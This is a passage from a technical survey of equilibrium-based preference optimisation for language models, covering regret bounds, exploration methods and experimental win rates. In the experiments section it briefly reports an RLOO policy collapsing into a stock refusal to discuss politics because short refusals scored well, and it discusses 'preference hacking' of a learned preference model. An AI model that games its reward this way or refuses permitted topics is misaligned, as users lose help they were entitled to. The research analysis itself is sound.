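Theorem 2 of Ye and colleagues again assumes a finite, realisable class $\mathcal P$ and an equilibrium oracle. Let $T$ be the smallest number of rounds that is at least $2d(\lambda,T)$, and let each round have

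$$m = \frac{18\,T\,\ln(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons. With $\lambda = \epsilon^2/9$, there is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a round in which the main agent's shortfall in the penalised game is at most $\epsilon$.

The main agent is an equilibrium of the fitted game, so its penalised preference under $\hat P_t$ is at least 1/2 against every opponent. The KL penalties are the same under the true preferences, so its true shortfall is at most the error in its fitted win rate against its strongest opponent.

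By the definition of the ratio, that error is at most $\Gamma_t$ times a number that depends on how well $\hat P_t$ fits the past data, and maximum likelihood keeps this number small. The strongest opponent is unknown, but the enhancer has the highest ratio of all policies, so its ratio is an upper bound on the strongest opponent's.

The last step is to show that the enhancer's ratio is low in at least one round. Over $T$ rounds, the squared ratios, each capped at 1, add up to at most $d(\lambda,T)$, which is at most $T/2$. At least one of them is therefore at most 1/2, so the uncertainty in that round is low.

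Suppose the eluder coefficient is 10, so that 20 rounds are enough, and take a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The logarithm in the formula is then 20.5, and the theorem requires about 740,000 comparisons per round, or 15 million in total. The theorem uses a constant of 18, but the proof appears to need only 3, which would reduce the total to 2.5 million. With 40 rounds, the theorem would require 61 million comparisons, because each round would also need more of them. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|\mathcal P|$ is about 11 billion, and each of the 20 rounds would need $4\times10^{14}$ comparisons. The penalty strength doesn't appear in the formula.

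Theorem 2 guarantees that some round is good but doesn't identify which. It may not be the last, since new answers can push the fitted model towards responses that judges have hardly compared. In theory the learner could pick the round in which the enhancer's ratio was lowest. Nobody can compute that ratio exactly for a neural network, so Ye and colleagues choose among the $T$ main agents using a validation set of prompts held back from training. This test is weaker than the theorem's, because a policy that beats the other 19 on those prompts may still lose to an opponent that resembles none of them.

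Ye and colleagues also describe a version that searches for the enhancer only among policies whose KL divergence from the main agent, multiplied by $\tau$, is small compared with their information ratio. With high probability these policies include the main agent's strongest opponent, so the argument above still works. The enhancer then approaches the equilibrium too, though more slowly. If log-probability ratios are bounded, its shortfall is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ when the main agent's is $\epsilon$.

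### What changes for a language model

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues run three rounds. In each round, they retrain the preference model on all the data so far, then train the main agent again from the reference policy, using self-play IPO in place of the equilibrium oracle. To make the loss converge, they had to divide each log-likelihood by the length of the response. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the usual loss has a target gap of 5 between the log-ratios of winner and loser. If both responses have 200 tokens, the modified loss raises that target to 1,000, far beyond what the penalised game allows.

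The enhancer changes even more. For each prompt, the main agent writes four responses, and a small knockout tournament picks the best one as the enhancer's response. This takes little compute and keeps the enhancer close to the main agent. Under a fitted reward, the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the main agent is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 0.64 for $n=4$. The tournament also brings better responses into the data each round.

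But the theorem requires responses on which the candidates disagree, and best-of-$n$ sampling selects responses that win instead. The practical enhancer can also choose only from responses that the main agent generates. In the example with the rare response, the theorem's enhancer would give $y^*$ immediately, but the practical enhancer's chance of giving it is at most four times the main agent's, or about one in 18 billion.

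### Logarithmic regret

The KL penalty makes learning faster, but Theorem 2 does not use this. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier proofs for general preferences discard the KL term and then apply standard techniques, so their rates are no better than without a penalty.

These rates are for regret, which here means the sum of the shortfalls of the policies learned in rounds 1 to $T$, with one or two comparisons a round. As in the offline setting, the penalty makes the shortfall roughly proportional to the square of the fitted model's error. Suppose the error after $t$ rounds is $1/\sqrt t$. Over 10,000 rounds, shortfalls equal to the errors would add up to about 199, while shortfalls equal to their squares would add up to about 9.8. The first sum grows like $\sqrt T$ and the second like $\ln T$.

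Zhao and colleagues prove this for a single learner that observes numerical rewards with noise. For $N$ candidate reward functions with eluder dimension $d$, the regret is of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln(NT)}{\tau}.$$

The learner has to be optimistic, meaning it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of every response it is unsure about. No assumption about coverage is necessary. A preference game is harder because its equilibrium has no explicit formula.

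### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret for general preferences with an algorithm that does not deliberately explore and so uses no bonus or enhancer. In each round, it fits the preference model by maximum likelihood, computes the equilibrium policy under that model, and asks a judge to compare one response from this policy with one from the reference policy.

This works because an equilibrium gives each response at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ and at most $e^{1/\tau}$ times its reference probability. A response that matters at equilibrium therefore can't be too rare in samples from the reference, and those samples will eventually correct any error about it. For a finite class of $N$ candidates that contains the truth, the regret is at most of order

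$$e^{1/\tau}\,d\,\ln(NT/\delta).$$

Learning can take a very long time, though. The factor $e^{1/\tau}$ is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about $3\times10^{43}$ at $\tau=0.01$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. The example with the rare response suggests that a factor of this kind is necessary, at least for a learner that breaks ties badly. Until $y^*$ appears in the data, both candidates fit equally well. A learner that keeps choosing the wrong one will need about $e^{1/(4\tau)} = e^{25}$ rounds to see $y^*$, and its shortfall stays near 0.25 until then.

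Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with some optimism. But the simulations used $\tau = 1$, where the exponential factor is only 2.7, so they don't test what happens under a weak penalty.

Their regret counts only the main agent's shortfall, not that of the reference policy or, in the work of Ye and colleagues, the enhancer. This is reasonable if paid annotators make the comparisons and the developer deploys only the final policy, but less so if users make the comparisons, because they also have to read the exploratory responses.

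### Optimism for both players

*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential factor by exploring deliberately. Its algorithm for one-step games fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium pair of policies. It then adds an uncertainty bonus to every payoff and finds the first player's best response to the second player's equilibrium policy. It also finds the second player's best response to the first player's equilibrium policy, this time with the bonus subtracted. Each best response plays one match against the equilibrium policy it was computed for, and the algorithm collects both results.

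The setup is sensible because a best response to a fixed opponent has an explicit formula, even though the equilibrium doesn't. The fixed opponent can be treated as part of the environment, so the single-learner proof applies to each player in turn.

Their regret is the sum of the duality gaps of the equilibrium pairs, so it includes both players' shortfalls. They assume that each payoff is linear in $d$ known features of the pair of responses and that the noise has light tails, as yes-or-no answers do. The regret then satisfies two bounds at once, which up to constants are

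$$\frac{d^2\ln^2(T/\delta)}{\tau}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\sqrt T\,\ln(T/\delta).$$

The logarithmic bound grows only in proportion to $1/\tau$. The other bound doesn't depend on $\tau$ and holds even without a penalty. With 10 features and $\tau = 0.1$, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the other after about two million rounds, ignoring constants and $\delta$. At $\tau = 0.01$, this takes about 400 million rounds.

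In games of $H$ steps, a player can gain by steering towards states where the opponent's policy is far from its reference policy, because the opponent's penalty counts in the player's favour. The value of a state can then be arbitrarily large, and ordinary confidence intervals fail. Nayak and colleagues therefore use equilibrium policies of the fitted game at every state, whose penalties can't exceed the number of steps left. They also use an enlarged bonus, which they call superoptimistic. With transitions and rewards linear in $d$ features, the regret bound is of order $d^3H^7\ln^2 T/\tau$, up to further logarithmic factors.

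Like the offline results for Markov games, this one doesn't cover the two-copy game, because both players see a common state.

### Penalties other than KL

All the proofs so far use the exponential form of KL-penalised policies. Lee and colleagues show that the fast rate has a more general cause. A simplified version of their argument uses two inequalities. Let $X$ be the main agent's shortfall, $D$ the total difference between its probabilities and those of its strongest opponent, and $e$ the largest error in the main agent's fitted win rate against any response.

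The main agent ties with itself under every antisymmetric model, so the fitted model makes no error about that match. It can be wrong about the strongest opponent only in so far as the opponent differs from the main agent, which gives $X \le De$. The penalty makes the objective curved, so an opponent that differs by $D$ from the main agent must gain at least $\tau D^2/2$ by doing so, and $X \ge \tau D^2/2$. Together these imply $D \le 2e/\tau$ and therefore

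$$X \le \frac{2e^2}{\tau}.$$

This argument relies only on the penalty being strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. KL, negative entropy and the chi-squared penalty are all strongly convex.

Lee and colleagues apply the idea to their bilinear preference model, in which a low-rank skew-symmetric matrix acts on $d$ features of each response. Their regret also counts only the main agent's shortfall. They need a coverage assumption with a constant $C_{\min}$, which depends on the set of available responses and is small when these cover the feature space poorly. Up to logarithmic factors, greedy sampling then has regret of order

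$$\min\left(\frac{d^4\ln^2T}{\tau\,C_{\min}},\; \frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right).$$

With 1,000 features, $d^4$ is a trillion. For such cases, a learner can explore for a while, fit the matrix once and then commit to the resulting equilibrium. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{rT/\tau}/C_{\min}^2$ for a matrix of rank $2r$. This grows faster with $T$ but has no explicit factor of $d$.

Nan and colleagues say that the greedy bound of Lee and colleagues is still exponential in $1/\tau$ under a KL penalty. The formula above has no such factor, so the exponential dependence would have to come from $C_{\min}$ or the constants.

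### Exploration in iterative methods

The methods with logarithmic regret all solve a game in every round. Developers of language models usually prefer iterative methods such as INPO, which update the policy directly from comparisons between its own responses. Nan and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling can fail in the way the rare response illustrates. For some preferences, INPO with $n$ samples a round keeps a duality gap above a fixed constant through all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

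$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\tau)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this result rules out success within about 3,400 samples at $\tau = 0.02$ and within 900 million at $\tau = 0.01$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the condition never holds, so the result does not apply. The result also concerns the worst case. In the reported experiments, INPO improved a language model at $\tau = 0.0025$, where $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ is $e^{100}$, so ordinary prompts are evidently not the worst case.

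Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), needs neither a preference model nor an equilibrium oracle. It adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and searches for an explorer policy. The explorer's role is similar to the enhancer's, but it looks for disagreement between the current policy and alternative policies rather than between preference models. The regret, measured by the duality gap, grows like $\sqrt T$ and only polynomially in $1/\tau$, apart from a coverage coefficient. The assumptions are demanding. The policy class must be finite, contain nearly every exact mirror descent step, and have bounded log-ratios.

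ENPO also needs many more comparisons than rounds. In round $t$, it uses about $t^3$ comparisons (a million in round 100) to estimate the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy. The total over $T$ rounds therefore grows like $T^4$. Since the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, halving it takes four times as many rounds and 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size.

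They also return to the approach of Ye and colleagues, with a fitted preference model, an equilibrium oracle and an explorer. The main change is that the explorer searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt, where the enhancer is a single policy chosen for its average uncertainty over all prompts. For a finite class with eluder coefficient $d$, the sum of duality gaps is at most of order

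$$\frac{d\,\ln(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

This algorithm achieves logarithmic regret for a general preference class, with no exponential factor. Like the original algorithm, it depends on an uncertainty measure that nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

### What a weak penalty costs

Whether logarithmic regret is an advantage depends on what the developer wants to approach. For a fixed $\tau$, a regret bound of order $\ln T/\tau$ means that reaching an average shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(\tau\epsilon)$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues' bound gives a number of order $1/\epsilon^2$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first is 10,000 comparisons and the second is a million, leaving out the factors for the size and complexity of the class.

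If the goal is a von Neumann winner, $\tau$ has to shrink along with $\epsilon$. When the two are proportional, $1/(\tau\epsilon)$ is again proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so the faster rate brings no gain. The outcome is much worse for greedy sampling, because its factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ becomes exponential in $1/\epsilon$. The original bound, which ignores the penalty, doesn't change.

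## Experiments on language models

Most of the convergence proofs don't cover neural networks, so only experiments can show whether equilibrium methods improve a language model. The experiments below use other language models as judges because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

### Accuracy of preference models

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On test pairs where the raters were confident, the preference model agreed with them up to 78% of the time and the reward model up to 76%.

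Ye and colleagues made the same comparison on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Reward | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Preference | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reward | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
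| Llama 3 8B | Preference | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The difference is large only on reasoning, where, with the 8B base model, the error rate is 12.2% for the reward model and 5.2% for the preference model. The training data contained little mathematics or code, so Ye and colleagues suggest that preference models may also generalise better. They tuned the training settings mainly for the reward model, so the table may understate the preference model's advantage.

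This advantage may arise because a model that sees two solutions side by side can look for the step where they differ. Cycles probably have little to do with it, since correct solutions beat incorrect ones and a score can represent that. A preference model can therefore be useful even when people's preferences are transitive.

### The first experiments

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts. They started every policy from the same fine-tuned model and trained it for 10,000 steps. They then used PaLM 2 Large, which is much larger than the model that supplied preferences during training, to compare the policies. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

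Most of the policies came from Nash-MD-PG, which trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with weight $\beta$ on the starting model. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each policy to an RLHF baseline trained with the reward model.

| Weight $\beta$ of the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
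| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The policy with $\beta = 0.125$ also beat self-play 59.2% of the time and each of the other policies more than half the time. But the win rate fell by eight points at $\beta = 0.25$, which is more than the margin of error, and then rose again. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the lead.

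The poor result at $\beta = 1$ seems more likely to come from the policy learning too little than from "preference hacking", the explanation that Munos and colleagues suggest. A policy that hacks preferences exploits flaws in the preference model, so it should at least do well under that model. This policy was trained to maximise its penalised preference over the starting model, but it reached only 0.933, the lowest of all the trained policies. The policy trained with $\beta = 0.125$ reached 0.986. Once a policy beats a fixed, weak opponent almost every time, it has little to learn from further comparisons, because most of them have the same result.

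The results also depended on the judge. Under the preference model used in training, self-play had a KL-penalised preference of 0.741 over the RLHF baseline, but with PaLM 2 as the judge, the baseline did slightly better. Part of this difference may come from the KL penalty, which is included only in the 0.741 figure.

Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that Nash-MD can run on a real language task. They do not claim that it compares equilibrium methods fairly with RLHF, because the two rely on different learned models. They also did not tune each method separately.

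Ye and colleagues tested their online method on Zephyr-SFT-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with a penalty weight of 0.1. They used a preference model based on Llama 3 8B instead of human judges. After three rounds, the online method won 78% of comparisons with offline IPO. The same preference model labelled the training data and decided these comparisons, so the figure mainly measures how well the method learned that model's preferences.

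AlpacaEval 2 is a more independent test, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The online method won 17.67% of the time, compared with 9.36% for offline IPO and 4.63% for the starting model.

Still, the equilibrium objective may not have caused the improvement. The online method also had new comparisons in every round and best-of-four sampling, whereas the offline methods had only two responses per prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an offline method that assumes a Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, scored 9.33%, practically the same as offline IPO. Isolating the effect of the equilibrium objective would have required a comparison with a score-based method that also collected new data.

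### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments compare more methods, but several still use the same model for training and judging.

| Experiment | Starting model | Source of training preferences | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Another Gemma 2, 2B | The same preference model |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 3, 27B |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Votes of five reward models | The same five models |
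| Nan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | One reward model, 8B | GPT-4 models |

Zhou and colleagues trained a model with each method for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints that did best against the starting model. The best checkpoint of EGPO, the extragradient method, beat the starting model 77.4% of the time. Nash-MD reached 72.9%, and magnetic preference optimisation, another method with a last-iterate guarantee, reached 71.9%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time and magnetic preference optimisation 51% to 53%.

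Implementation made a bigger difference than the choice between these algorithms. Zhou and colleagues obtained the 72.9% by implementing Nash-MD as gradient steps on an IPO loss. An existing implementation of Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient version, reached only 55.2%. A poor result for a named method may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the method.

Tiapkin and colleagues used a separate, larger judge, which makes their results more convincing. Their proximal point method, Nash Prox, beat self-play IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. They did not compare it against Nash-MD or EGPO because they estimated that the available implementations would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

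On the language task, online DPO, which assumes each response has a score, beat self-play IPO 52.8% of the time. But it diverged in the synthetic game, where no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. This assumption evidently did much less harm on the language task.

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a lighter version of their exploration method, in three training runs per setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, DENPO won 55.1% of comparisons with an early version of GPT-4, compared with 50.8% for INPO, 45.3% for XPO (online DPO with added exploration), and 36.4% for the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DENPO led INPO by only 2.1 points.

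DENPO's lead on Arena-Hard depended on large update steps. At INPO's default step size, the two methods were level. With steps eight times as large, DENPO reached 55.1%, while INPO fell to 17.7%, far below the starting model. DENPO adds exploration and a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. That term could explain much of DENPO's tolerance for large steps, but this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of exploration.

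*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy against several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of itself. Wu and colleagues argue that a single opponent leads to oscillation and narrow exploration, and they report better results than two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks. If the payoff is the average win rate against the opponents, the extra players don't change the symmetric equilibrium, because all the opponents play the same policy there and the average equals the win rate against one. Extra opponents can still make training more stable. The method can also use scores from a reward model, which makes it harder to tell where a gain comes from.

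### A case with conflicting judges

The experiment by Pásztor and colleagues comes closest to reproducing the divided populations that motivate equilibrium methods. They took a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, fitted one reward model to each attribute, and treated the five models as voters. The complexity voter preferred simpler answers, and the verbosity voter preferred shorter ones.

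The reward-based baseline, RLOO, maximised the average of the five scores. Nash-MD-PG beat it 60.7% of the time. The next table compares both policies with the starting model on each attribute.

| Attribute | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 32% | 65% |
| Correctness | 39% | 63% |
| Coherence | 52% | 73% |
| Complexity | 89% | 76% |
| Verbosity | 85% | 86% |

RLOO had collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics. The refusal was short and simple, so it scored well on two of the five attributes. An average of scores allows large gains on two attributes to outweigh losses on the other three, whereas in a vote no attribute can count for more than a fifth. The result therefore illustrates a difference between the two objectives, although it doesn't depend on cycles. Pásztor and colleagues also trained RLOO with the weakest of the three penalties they tried, and a stronger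 one might have prevented the collapse.

Repeated sampling showed a similar difference. Pásztor and colleagues drew five answers per prompt from each policy and kept the best one for a randomly chosen attribute. RLOO's win rate against the starting model fell from 59% with one answer to 34% with five, because its answers hardly varied. Nash-MD-PG's win rate stayed at about 72%.

Nash-MD-PG worked best here with $\beta = 0.75$, a setting that lost badly to the RLHF baseline in the summarisation experiment. Pásztor and colleagues chose the settings by win rate against the starting model, a criterion that may favour training mostly against that model. The best $\beta$ in one experiment may not be the best in another.

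### Distance from equilibrium

The four experiments in the design table report win rates against a few opponents or benchmark scores. None measures the duality gap of a trained language model, which is infeasible to compute exactly because it depends on the strongest of all possible opponents. Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measure duality gaps only in small synthetic games, as do Tiapkin and colleagues for their related measure of shortfall.

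Each win rate against a policy puts a lower limit on that policy's gap. In the summarisation experiment, the RLHF baseline lost to Nash-MD-PG 59.8% of the time, so its gap under PaLM 2's preferences is at least about $2 \times 0.598 - 1 = 0.196$. The lower limit for self-play is 0.184. The best Nash-MD-PG policy beat all its opponents, so we can't tell from the tournament how far it is from a von Neumann winner, and an untested opponent could still beat it easily.

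The Stackelberg experiment offers a harder test, because the Follower's revised answers beat Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time. At the penalty weight of 0.001 used here, an opponent could beat the regularised equilibrium that often only if its KL divergence from the reference exceeded the equilibrium policy's by at least

$$\frac{0.594 - 0.5}{0.001} = 94.$$

Either the revised answers had moved that much further from the starting model, or Nash-MD-PG had not reached the regularised equilibrium.

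A more direct check would be to train a new opponent specifically to beat the finished policy and report the opponent's win rate. This would still give only a lower bound on the gap, but it would be a much stricter test than playing against the starting model, which almost every method beats.

### Evidence about cycles

Three of PaLM 2's majority preferences in the summarisation tournament form a cycle. The RLHF baseline beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one of the averaged policies 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat the RLHF baseline 51.0% of the time. All three results are within the margin of error of 50%, so they are not evidence of a real cycle.

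Zhou and colleagues say that their preference model behaves non-transitively because magnetic preference optimisation has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model but beats Nash-MD directly. This isn't a cycle either. Both methods beat the starting model, so magnetic preference optimisation ranks first, Nash-MD second and the starting model last. Average win rates between policies can show this pattern even when a single score determines the preference between any two responses.

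In the experiment by Nan and colleagues, a single reward model supplied the training comparisons, so preferences between individual responses could not form cycles. INPO and DENPO must therefore have outperformed XPO for another reason, such as more effective training or the choice of win rates as the objective.

Only Pásztor and colleagues demonstrated cycles in the preferences they trained on. They compared 20 responses from four models for each prompt and found at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Twenty responses form 1,140 groups of three, so a single cycle is weak evidence that preferences are seriously inconsistent. About a third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles. A cycle among poor responses also doesn't affect the von Neumann winner if some other response beats them all.

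Some of the cycles may come from errors in the five reward models, whose accuracy on held-out data ranged from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity. The reported win rates are averages over all prompts, so they don't show whether Nash-MD-PG did better on the prompts with cycles. Comparing results on prompts with and without cycles would test the main argument for equilibrium methods more directly.

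### Use in deployed systems

The win rates above come from research models with at most eight billion parameters, and none of the experiments described here involves a deployed product. Nash-MD is available in TRL, an open-source training library that both Zhou and colleagues and Pásztor and colleagues used, but its availability there doesn't show that any deployed model uses it. By contrast, Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems that came from training pipelines based on the Bradley-Terry model.
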